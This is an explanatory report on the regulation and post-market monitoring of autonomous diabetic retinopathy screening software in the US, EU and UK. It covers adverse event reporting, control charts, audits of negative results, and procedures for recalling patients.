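The FDA's clearance letter to Eyenuk for the 2023 update of EyeArt lists duties that continue after clearance, including reporting adverse events. The rules for these reports are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR), the manufacturer must also investigate each event and try to obtain any missing information.

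Clinics have fewer duties than manufacturers, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to; malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Hospital or outpatient facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
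| Hospital or outpatient facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Physician's office | Nothing | – | – |

Primary care offices are the main intended setting for autonomous screening. Those that count as physicians' offices do not have to report even a patient's blindness, though they can do so voluntarily. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions.

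It is also unclear when a missed case counts as a malfunction. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including claims in the labelling, or to perform as intended. Software with a labelled sensitivity of 87% will miss about one case in eight even when it works as described, so a manufacturer could argue that a single miss is not a malfunction. That argument would be much harder to make if sensitivity fell to 60%, but no one could detect the fall without counting missed cases.

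### Complaints and recalls

The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device's performance, safety or other qualities after its release. If a clinic emails the manufacturer to say that the software missed advanced retinopathy, that email is a complaint, even though the clinic did not have to send it. The manufacturer must evaluate it and decide whether the event is reportable.

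Since 2 February 2026, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has required manufacturers to follow the international standard ISO 13485. Under the standard, manufacturers must gather feedback after production and use it to manage risk. They can meet this requirement with complaints, service records and published studies, without grading any patient's photographs.

RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* lists three sets of recall rules. Part 7 covers voluntary recalls, Part 806 covers notifying the FDA of corrections and removals, and Part 810 covers recalls that the agency orders. A recall does not always require users to stop using the product. For screening software, the remedy might be an update or a return to an earlier version.

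### Why a missed case rarely becomes a report

Suppose the software gives a negative result for a man who has retinopathy at ETDRS level 35 but no symptoms, and does so again a year later. Two years after that, an optometrist finds more advanced disease.

This looks like ordinary progression to the optometrist, because retinopathy often develops or worsens between examinations. The optometrist also may not know that software screened the man earlier. Someone would have to retrieve the old photographs and have them regraded to discover the error.

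Even then, the miss might not be reportable. Under Part 803, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A delay in diagnosing early disease usually does none of these. If the man had lost sight, the manufacturer would have to report the injury, but only after learning of it.

False alarms are discovered more quickly than missed cases, because a specialist soon examines the patient and finds a healthy retina. But they rarely injure anyone, so they seldom lead to reports either. Adverse event reports are therefore likely to be few whether or not the system is accurate.

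### One adverse event report

The FDA files retinopathy screening software under the product code PIB. On 30 May 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* page, which collects the records for each type of device, showed one adverse event report under this code, from 2025, and no recalls. The records shown appear to start in about 2021, since they leave out the authorisation of IDx-DR and the first clearance of EyeArt. They also predate the clearance of iPredict-DR, which the FDA placed under the same code in July.

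The single report carries the codes for glaucoma and increased eye pressure, but the page does not name the product or describe what happened. There are at least two possible explanations that do not involve a missed case of retinopathy. The software may have cleared a patient who had glaucoma, which LumineticsCore, for example, does not screen for, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*. Or dilating drops may have raised the pressure, a rare but well-known complication.

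FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using adverse event reports to estimate or compare rates of harm. Many events go unreported, the agency often cannot verify the cause, and the database does not record how often clinics use each device.

The lack of recalls needs similar caution, because a search by product code can miss related products. In January 2022, the Canadian company Diagnos recalled version 4.7.2 of CARA, a retinal analysis system, because it had AI features that might lack FDA authorisation. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022) files it under NFJ, the code for software that manages eye images, so a buyer who searched only under PIB would not find it. Diagnos emailed its one affected customer, in California, and told it to stop using that version immediately. The record gives no evidence that the software was inaccurate.

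### How little US use there has been

US clinics have used these systems so little that even a good reporting system would have had few cases to work with. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 3,440 billing records for AI eye screening from 2019 to 2023 in TriNetX, a database covering 107 million patients. If one in ten of those patients had diabetes, that would be about one screening for every 3,000 people with diabetes over the whole period. The true number of screenings is higher, because the database does not cover every clinic and clinics do not bill every screening under the AI screening code.

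Even this small number of screenings should have produced many more missed cases than reports. If 19% of the people screened had more-than-mild DR, as in the unenriched part of the IDx-DR trial, there would have been about 650 cases. At that trial's sensitivity of 87.4%, the software would have missed about 80 of them. Most of the missed cases would probably have been at level 35, and few are likely to have caused serious injury by now. This rough calculation shows why a single report is almost no help in estimating how often the software misses disease.

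### What the FDA has proposed

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The draft encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the guidance on its second-tier list of documents to finish if resources permitted. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a top priority for the next 12 months. Even final guidance would not bind manufacturers.

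In a separate *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked companies, clinicians and the public which measures they use to evaluate AI devices in real use, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines. The agency acknowledges that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. FDA says the request does not propose any change in policy.

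Two developments in 2026 went further, though neither created a duty for retinal screening:

- In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that covers monitoring after sale, but only for devices that use generative AI. The cleared retinopathy systems classify photographs and do not generate content.
- On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit organisation that works on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices.

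ECRI had already been looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). If the work stays in hospitals, it may not cover the primary care offices where autonomous screening is supposed to take place. Health Data Management also reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises buyers to decide in advance how they would notice a failing device and who has the authority to switch it off. Clinics can do this without waiting for a new rule.

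### What European manufacturers must do

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to look for evidence after sale as well as respond to complaints. Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan that sets out what data it will collect and how it will decide whether the balance of benefit and risk has changed.

The plan must also cover post-market clinical follow-up, which means collecting clinical data on the device in use to keep its clinical evaluation up to date. The manufacturer can run a new study, analyse a patient register, or use less demanding methods such as user feedback and literature reviews. A manufacturer that considers follow-up unnecessary must justify omitting it. A notified body could press for a new accuracy study, but the regulation does not require every manufacturer of screening software to run one.

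The manufacturer summarises its findings in a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. The report must include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the device and who they are. These figures would help fill one gap in the US data, but the public does not normally see the reports. Only manufacturers of class III and implantable devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, which excludes most retinopathy software because it is in class IIa or IIb.

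Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two if it is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include those that cause harm indirectly, so sight loss after a delayed diagnosis can count. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. These trend reports could in principle reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity, but only if someone finds and counts the missed cases.

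The AI Act will add duties for manufacturers and clinics. It classes medical AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which includes screening software in class IIa or above. The manufacturer will have to collect and analyse performance data systematically throughout the system's life and state its accuracy in the instructions. A clinic will have to monitor the system according to the instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

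The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to screening software. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duties will not require manufacturers to publish the sensitivity they measure once the software is in use.

### What Great Britain and its screening programmes require

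New surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They resemble the EU's and apply to devices with either a UKCA or a CE mark. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within similar deadlines, and write periodic safety reports on the same one-year or two-year cycle. The MHRA can ask to see these reports, but manufacturers do not have to publish them. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

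England's diabetic eye screening programme has its own quality checks in addition to device law. Graders regularly take tests on standard image sets, another grader rereads a sample of the photographs the first one cleared, and a national quality assurance service visits local programmes. Local programmes must also report and investigate suspected screening incidents, which lets them trace missed cases in a way US primary care cannot.

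These checks were designed for human graders. The UK National Screening Committee had not recommended automated grading when it opened its consultation in May 2026, so England has no established routine for checking software. The programme's published performance measures cover how many people attend, how quickly they get results and how soon hospitals see those with urgent disease, but not the sensitivity of grading.

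### Does anyone have to measure and publish sensitivity?

| | Evidence the manufacturer must collect after sale | Must anyone measure sensitivity in use? | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Complaints, other feedback and reports of harm | No | No |
| European Union | Data set out in a surveillance plan, including clinical follow-up | Only if the plan includes it | No, for class IIa and IIb |
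| Great Britain | Data set out in a surveillance plan | Only if the plan includes it | No |

The FDA can sometimes order a manufacturer to carry out a surveillance study of a class II device, for example if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can also require surveillance through special controls, as it did in 2026 for software that assesses skin lesions. Manufacturers of retinopathy software have no duty under either power until the agency uses it.

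### The case for a duty, and its cost

Brant and colleagues recommend that companies monitor their products in use and publish the results, because cameras and patients change and an update meant to improve the software can make it worse. Their study shows that monitoring is feasible. Google and its partners had graders reassess 4,537 photographs from a service that had screened more than 600,000 people in India. The software had referred all 146 people with severe or proliferative disease, but it had failed to refer 3.7% of those with sight-threatening disease, which also includes macular edema. The study left out photographs on which the graders could not agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

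The researchers believed this was the first large study of its kind for any approved eye AI. It appeared in March 2025, almost seven years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Relying on companies to volunteer evidence has therefore produced little, and what they share may be too favourable because they can keep poor results private. Many companies also declined to take part in the London and veterans' comparisons.

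Brant and colleagues acknowledge that the process is costly. Three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, for a total of at least 13,600 readings. Even if regulators required only manufacturers to do this work, manufacturers would need clinics to cooperate, because they may not have the right to keep the photographs and rarely see the results of later eye examinations.

Industry groups worry more broadly about badly designed rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, responding to the FDA's paper on generative AI in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI Act to align with device law and avoid fragmented rules, according to Zhou and Gattinger (2024) in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm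 of AI in MedTech*.

Delay is a weaker objection to measurement after sale than to evidence required before it, because patients can use the product while the manufacturer collects the data. Cost is a stronger objection, because if the expense kept cameras out of clinics whose patients would otherwise have no eye examination, a requirement meant to catch missed cases could leave more disease undetected.

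Low use also limits what a monitoring duty could achieve. If experts had graded the photographs from all 3,440 billed screenings, the roughly 650 expected cases would have been enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points for each of three equally used products. Most of the billing probably dates from 2021 or later, when the billing code took effect. Splitting the cases by year as well as by product would widen the margin to about 7 points, too wide to detect a modest decline in sensitivity.

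Regulators could avoid much of this problem by tying reporting to the number of people screened. A manufacturer might have to publish an estimate of accuracy after every few thousand screenings, with ungradable results reported separately, while manufacturers of products with few users could contribute to a shared study. The cost would then rise with use, and small companies would not have to produce annual figures too imprecise to show a change.

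## How to monitor accuracy in use

Regulators do not require anyone to measure a system's sensitivity once clinics are using it, so a programme that wants the figure has to measure it or get the manufacturer to. The fullest published example is the monitoring of ARDA, Google's CE-marked system, at Aravind Eye Hospitals in Tamil Nadu, India.

### Quarterly sampling in Tamil Nadu

About once a quarter, Brant and colleagues drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all uses of ARDA. Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph. The published results cover 4,537 photographs from Aravind, one per person. Staff took them between January 2019 and July 2023 at 45 sites, with three camera models.

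| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease | 97.0% | 92.6% to 99.2% |
| Specificity for severe or proliferative disease | 96.4% | 95.7% to 97.0% |
| Severe or proliferative cases not referred | 0 of 146 | not given |
| Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease, including macular edema | 95.9% | 93.0% to 97.4% |
| Sight-threatening cases not referred | 3.7% of 398 | not given |
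| Photographs the software could not grade | 20.9% | not given |
| Photographs the ophthalmologists could not grade | 13.1% | not given |

The software graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but clinics refer patients with moderate disease too. The published percentages imply that it called about a dozen other severe cases ungradable, so the zero in the table depends partly on the rule that clinics refer everyone with an ungradable photograph.

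The service missed none of the 146 cases, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that it has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. At a miss rate of 2.5%, it would have failed to refer more than 500 others with disease that advanced.

The referral rule leads to many referrals, especially of older people. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Google had set the quality filter to protect the accuracy of the remaining results, and the researchers note that each institution could in principle have its own setting.

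### What the Indian results leave open

Excluding photographs on which the graders disagreed probably raised the measured accuracy. The graders also saw only the photographs, without OCT, and identified macular edema from exudates near the macula.

The setting was fairly similar to those in the software's training data, which included photographs from Indian hospitals. Many of the authors work for Google, which had an interest in a good result. The sites differed in how much they relied on ARDA. At the tertiary hospitals, ophthalmologists examined every patient, and at the vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed cases remotely. Only the diabetes clinics offered photography and ARDA without a full eye examination. A missed case would do the most harm there, but the headline figures combine all three kinds of site.

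The main text also gives no results by quarter or by camera. If 10% of the cases came from one camera and the software detected 70% of those and all of the others, overall sensitivity would still be 97%.

Quarterly results would have shown little because each sample was too small. Severe or proliferative disease was present in 3.7% of gradable photographs, so 400 photographs would contain about 13 cases. The Aravind data average only eight such cases per quarter. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the system would still miss at most one of 13 cases about 62% of the time, a result that would look normal.

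Sensitivity can also fall without any fault in the software. Brant and colleagues cite a Thai study of the same system in which sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% at patients' first screening and 90.1% at their second, within two years. Chance may explain some of the drop. The first round may also have found long-standing, obvious disease and left newer, subtler cases for the second. A programme comparing its third year with its first should therefore do so at each level of severity.

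### Signals that need no grading

Grading is slow and expensive, so a practical programme tracks figures that the system already produces and pays experts to grade a sample of photographs at regular intervals. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of accuracy. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

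A clinic can record these figures for every site and camera without any grading:

- the share of people with an ungradable result, and the share of photographs that staff had to retake
- the share of people who needed dilating drops
- the share of people with a positive result
- the distribution of the software's scores, if the manufacturer supplies them
- the camera's model, settings and software version, and the version of the screening software

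Some of these figures make sense only together. If a lens gets dirty, operators may compensate by dilating more pupils, so the dilation rate will rise while the ungradable rate stays the same. The ungradable rate also depends on patients' ages. Based on the Indian figures, if the share of people over 60 rose from 34% to 50%, the ungradable rate would rise from 20.9% to 23.7% with no change in the equipment.

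The log of settings matters because settings can change even when the camera stays the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, a UK study of breast X-ray machines, found that updates can alter image processing and that services sometimes cannot reverse them. If a retinal clinic does not record the date of a camera update, it will struggle to connect the update with a later change in results.

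England already compares its human-graded screening services in a similar way. The national guidance, *Diabetic eye screening*, uses four figures for each local service:

- the share of non-referred patients who have mild retinopathy
- the referral rate
- the share of severe referrals that are for active proliferative disease
- the ungradable rate

A service must investigate if any of the four figures is more than three standard deviations from the national average, or if their combination scores above 95% on a scale of atypicality.

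Low figures can be a warning. In one worked example from the guidance, a service finds mild retinopathy in only 14.0% of its non-referred patients, 3.6 standard deviations below average, and classes only 1.9% of patients as ungradable, just under the national standard of 2% to 4%. Its graders may be missing early disease, or grading photographs too poor to read reliably. Under the guidance, the service should check for both. Software with a lenient quality filter could produce the same pattern.

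The English statisticians also had to widen their limits. Ordinary limits assume that services' rates differ only by chance, but most services fell outside them because their populations differ. The programme now uses a random-effects model, which estimates how much services normally differ and flags only those that differ by more. A company monitoring its software at hundreds of clinics would need to do the same to avoid investigating clinics just because their patients are older.

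### A control chart for the positive rate

A control chart compares each new batch of results with limits set around the normal rate. If the normal positive rate is *p* and a batch contains *n* people, the usual limits are:

*p* ± 3 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

In the earlier example, a new camera lowers every score by 0.5 while the threshold stays fixed. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease, positive results fall from 180 to 112 (from 18% to about 11% of those screened), and sensitivity falls from 90% to 78%.

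| People per batch | Limits around 18% | Chance that one batch after the change gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.9% to 26.1% | about 26% |
| 500 | 12.8% to 23.2% | about 88% |
| 1,000 | 14.4% to 21.6% | over 99% |

The expected rate of 11% is within the limits for a batch of 200, so the change usually won't trigger an alarm. That rate is well outside the limits for a batch of 1,000. A clinic that screens 200 people a month would therefore wait five months for a reliable alarm, and the software would miss about 12 more people than usual in that time.

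Tracking the scores themselves gives a faster warning, because reducing each score to a yes or no discards most of the information. In the same example, the average score falls by 0.5, and a chart of the average would detect this in a single batch of 200 more than 99% of the time. Some products show staff only the final result, so a clinic should ask for access to the scores before it signs a contract.

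A cumulative chart is another way to avoid waiting for a large batch. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts for two commercial chest X-ray products on stored NHS images. They predicted each patient's chance of a positive result from age and sex, then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds had doubled or halved.

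In the retinal example, with a normal positive rate of 18%, a chart designed to detect a halving of the odds of a positive result would add 0.0943 to a running total for each negative result and subtract 0.5988 for each positive one, with zero as the minimum. While the camera works normally, the total keeps falling back towards zero. After the change, it rises by about 1.7 per 100 patients until it crosses the alarm limit. Luis and colleagues set their limits by simulating 5,000 runs of normal results for each finding and accepting a false alarm in about 5% of them.

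In their study, the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days. The team extracted one hospital trust's data too late, so it could report image and output monitoring for only the other trust. A screening programme needs to keep each patient's scores and photographs at least until the next examination, if privacy law and the contract allow it.

A breast screening study shows how the positive rate can serve as an alarm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography software silently at 12 NHS sites, using a threshold chosen on images from 2016. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.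 The AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the live test, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

That change was large and in the direction staff notice. Kelly and colleagues also found marked variation from week to week, which would make a smaller change hard to see.

### Changes that a chart cannot explain or detect

An alarm does not show what caused it. If the prevalence of disease fell from 10% to 5%, perhaps because earlier screening rounds had found most existing cases, the positive rate would drop to 14%. That is also outside the limits for a batch of 1,000, even though the software would be as accurate as before.

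*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for telling these causes apart without grading. The method compares new data with a reference set, using both the software's scores and a separate neural network's numerical description of each image. The scores were better for detecting a change in prevalence, and the image descriptions for detecting a change of equipment. In mammograms from 250 examinations, tests on the scores detected 25% of scanner changes, while most of the tests on the image descriptions detected at least 80%.

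The method then estimates the new prevalence from the scores and resamples the reference set to match it. If the images still differ, something other than prevalence has changed. In a test on retinal photographs, the method identified every simulated image change from 250 images. That test was easy because the researchers created the changes by mixing public collections from India, France and the United States, some of which included phone pictures. Two clinic cameras in the same town would differ much less. The method also cannot distinguish a change of camera from a change in the kind of patient, so staff would still need the equipment log.

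A statistical test can also detect a change that makes no difference to patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a research model on retinal photographs from California and tested several ways of detecting changes in the images. The best method was to train a second network to tell old photographs from new ones. With 500 test images, it always detected a switch to photographs of only adequate quality. Yet the research model's sensitivity for referable disease was 66% on those photographs and 67% on excellent ones.

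Other changes in patients, such as a different mix of ethnic groups, could matter more. The same model's sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images. Koch and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and say that not every change needs correction.

The opposite failure is more dangerous because it is harder to detect. Suppose blur lowers only the scores of diseased eyes, as in the last row of the earlier example. Sensitivity again falls from 90% to 78%, but the positive rate falls only from 18% to 16.8%. A batch would need about 9,200 people before the expected positive rate reached the alarm limit, or about 5,700 if the programme tracked the average score instead. A programme could miss more than a tenth of the cases it used to detect for years while every chart looked normal.

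Some researchers try to estimate accuracy directly from ungraded results. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, do this using the model's own confidence. If a model averages 90% confidence and is well calibrated, about 90% of its answers should be correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially about the more common class, so the researchers use graded images to adjust the confidence separately for each class. They report that their accuracy estimates had 43% less error than those from earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

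However, the adjustment is based on the old images and may not hold for the new ones. If a blurred photograph hides every lesion, the software may give a diseased eye a healthy result with high confidence, and the estimate will count that error as a correct answer. To find such errors, someone has to look at the photographs again or examine the patient.

### Auditing negative results

When software works alone, nobody routinely rereads the photographs it clears. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on the same problem in radiology, suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the software's normal results. A retinopathy programme can do the same and use the findings to estimate sensitivity.

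Suppose software screens 10,000 people and flags 1,500, of whom 900 turn out to have disease. Graders read the photographs of 300 people chosen at random from the 8,500 with negative results, and find three missed cases. The calculation is:

1. Three in 300 is 1%, so about 85 of the 8,500 cleared people have disease.
2. The total number with disease is about 900 + 85 = 985.
3. Sensitivity is about 900 ÷ 985, or 91%.

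This estimate is based on only three missed cases. The 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 18 to 246 missed cases overall, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. Even an audit that found no missed cases would be compatible with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Negative results audited | Missed cases found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 91% | 78% to 98% |
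| 900 | 9 | 91% | 85% to 96% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 91% | 88% to 94% |

Graders' mistakes can distort an audit as much as chance does. If a grader wrongly reports disease in 1% of healthy eyes, 300 negative results will produce about three false "misses", as many as the real ones in the example. A second grader should check each apparent miss, and the patient should have an eye examination. Graders also should not see the software's result. When Luis and colleagues asked clinicians to accept or reject AI findings in ten sessions over three months, agreement with the AI rose at one of the two sites, possibly because the clinicians had begun to defer to it.

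The example assumes that the programme knows which of the 1,500 flagged people have disease. Many people do not attend their referral, and those who attend may differ from the rest. A programme with poor attendance should have the same graders read a sample of positive results, mixed in with the negatives so that the graders cannot tell what the AI reported. Using photographs for the negatives and full examinations for the positives would also overstate sensitivity, because graders would miss disease outside the frame in people the AI had called negative.

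### Choosing photographs by score

Missed cases often have scores just below the threshold, so a programme can find more of them by sampling those results more heavily. Suppose 85 of 8,500 negative results are missed cases, and 70 of them are among the 1,000 results with scores close to the threshold. A random sample of 300 from those 1,000 would contain about 21 missed cases, compared with about three in a random sample of 300 from all 8,500.

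The programme has to weight the results, as in the enriched test described earlier. Twenty-one in 300 is 7%, which gives 70 missed cases among the 1,000 people in the group. Applying 7% to all 8,500 negatives would wrongly give 595 missed cases and a sensitivity of only 60%.

The graders also need to read some of the low-scoring photographs. If they read 300 photographs that scored near the threshold and 600 from the other 7,500 people, the estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 1,800. Leaving out the low scores would save more work, but the audit would then miss a camera that hides lesions so completely that diseased eyes score like healthy ones.

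### Learning from later eye examinations

A programme can also check the later eye examination records of people with negative results. These examinations can reveal disease that no grader could see in the original photographs, such as swelling visible only on OCT. They also provide larger numbers. If records were available for 40% of the 8,500 people with negative results, and missed cases were as common in that 40% as in the whole group, the examinations would identify about 34 missed cases.

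Some of the disease found later will have developed after the screening. To separate these new cases from missed ones, graders need to reread the original photographs without knowing what happened to the patients. These photographs should be mixed with others from people who stayed healthy, because graders who know that a patient later developed disease are more likely to see signs of it.

Breast screening shows how much follow-up can change measured sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 91.3% for the Google software when they counted only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found later, during 39 months of follow-up. Some of the later cancers would have been invisible or absent at the original screening, so not all of the drop reflects errors by the software. But a programme that checks only its own positive results would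 not count any of these later cancers.

In England, *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015) recommends collecting data from sight-loss registers and from hospitals' records of laser treatment. Both sources are imperfect, because severe sight loss may appear years after a missed case and ophthalmologists differ in when they start treatment. In the US, a patient's eye specialist also often uses a different record system from the clinic. People who attend an eye examination may be healthier or sicker than those who don't, so a random audit is still necessary.

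### Deciding when to act

A programme should choose its triggers for action before it sees any results. With 900 cases found among the positives, six missed cases in an audit of 300 negatives would put estimated sensitivity at 84%, just below the English standard for human graders. An audit of this size would find six or more missed cases about 8% of the time if true sensitivity were still 91%, and about 95% of the time if it had fallen to 75%. Six is therefore a reasonable trigger, though the programme would still need a larger audit to measure the loss of sensitivity.

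Waiting until the whole confidence interval lies below the minimum would be a mistake, because patients would keep receiving unreliable results while the evidence built up. Human reading can protect them in the meantime.

| Trigger | First check | Action until staff know the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable or dilation rate rises at one site | Lens, lighting, operators' technique and patients' ages | Continue screening and correct any fault |
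| Positive rate or average score crosses its limits on one camera | Equipment log, then a graded sample from before and after the change | Have people read all negative results from that camera |
| The same change appears at every site on one date | Version of the screening software | Return to human reading, or to the earlier version if the manufacturer supports it |
| A cleared patient proves to have had proliferative disease | Graders reread the original photographs | Arrange urgent care and audit other results from that camera |
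| Audit finds six or more missed cases in 300 negatives | Second grader confirms each case | Have people read all negative results and extend the audit |

A clinic can use human reading only if it has arranged it in advance. A primary care office with no trained graders needs a standing agreement with a remote reading service. Without one, it will have to stop screening and refer everyone for an ordinary eye examination.

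England's rules for screening incidents offer a model for the investigation. Under *Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes*, the local service has three working days to establish the facts. Regional quality assurance staff and the public health team that oversees the service then have two days to classify the problem and agree on a response. The quality assurance staff can recommend restricting or suspending screening. For serious incidents, outside experts advise the investigators but do not make the decisions.

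That last rule suits software manufacturers. The company has the logs and understands the algorithm, so investigators need its help, but it has a financial interest in blaming the camera or the clinic. A named clinician independent of the company should decide whether to switch the software off. In a US clinic without the support of a national quality service, that clinician also needs to know whom to call about a fault, even just before a weekend.

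### Whom to recall

The English *Screening incident glossary* uses the term "look back" for a review of screening records to find people whom an incident has harmed or put at risk. For a camera fault, the review should start from the last date with good evidence that the camera was working properly. The date of the alarm is too late, because the chart takes time to show a fault.

Suppose the camera in the control chart example screened 1,000 people before the alarm. The software cleared 888 of them, 22 of whom have disease. Recalling all 888 would mean about 40 appointments for each case found. Graders could read the stored photographs first. If they recognise 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones, the clinic would recall about 63 people and find 20 of the 22 cases.

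Rereading the photographs works only if the disease is visible in them. If the fault was blur or a dirty lens, rereading may fail for the same reason the software did, and the clinic should invite everyone back for new photographs. It can start with people whose diabetes is long-standing or poorly controlled, because they are more likely to have disease that needs prompt treatment.

The clinic should also tell patients why it is calling them. Healthcare providers in England have a legal duty to inform patients and apologise when an incident has caused at least moderate harm.

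### Testing again after an update or a new camera

To check a software update, the clinic or manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same stored local photographs. Graders then need to read only the cases on which the versions disagree, because the versions are equally accurate on the rest.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 people, and graders read those 40 sets of photographs. The new version flagged 15 people the old one cleared, and two of them have disease. The old version flagged 25 people the new one cleared, and six of them have disease. The new version finds four fewer cases and raises six fewer false alarms. The difference between six cases and two could easily be chance, so the clinic should run more photographs through both versions before accepting or rejecting the update.

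Testing a new camera requires new photographs. Staff can photograph the same people with the old and new cameras at one visit, as Eyenuk did for EyeArt. The test can be small if it compares the software's scores. If the difference between a person's two scores typically varies by 0.5 from one person to the next, 30 people are enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.2, so a drop of 0.5 would be obvious. The group should include people with known retinopathy, because a camera that fails to show lesions may change only their scores. A comparison of this size can reveal a serious fault, but it cannot replace an accuracy study.

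The control chart also needs new limits after a change. Staff should calculate them only once the tests show that the new version or camera is working properly. If they base the limits on the first month's results without waiting for the tests, the chart won't flag a fault that was present from the start.

### What to publish

A useful report gives the numbers of people behind each percentage and separates the results by site, camera and software version. Tang recommends reporting by camera because overall figures can hide failures. The report should cover:

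- how many people the programme screened, how many left without a result and how many had a positive result
- how it chose photographs for grading, how many it excluded and why
- how many missed cases the graders found, at each level of severity
- estimated sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals
- how many people with positive or ungradable results attended an eye examination
- every alarm, update and camera change, with its date and what the programme did about it

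Other programmes can combine these counts to estimate sensitivity more precisely. One audit with three missed cases in 300 gives a range of 78% to 98%. If five similar programmes used the same software, camera and grading rules and each found three missed cases, their combined results would narrow the range to about 87% to 95%.
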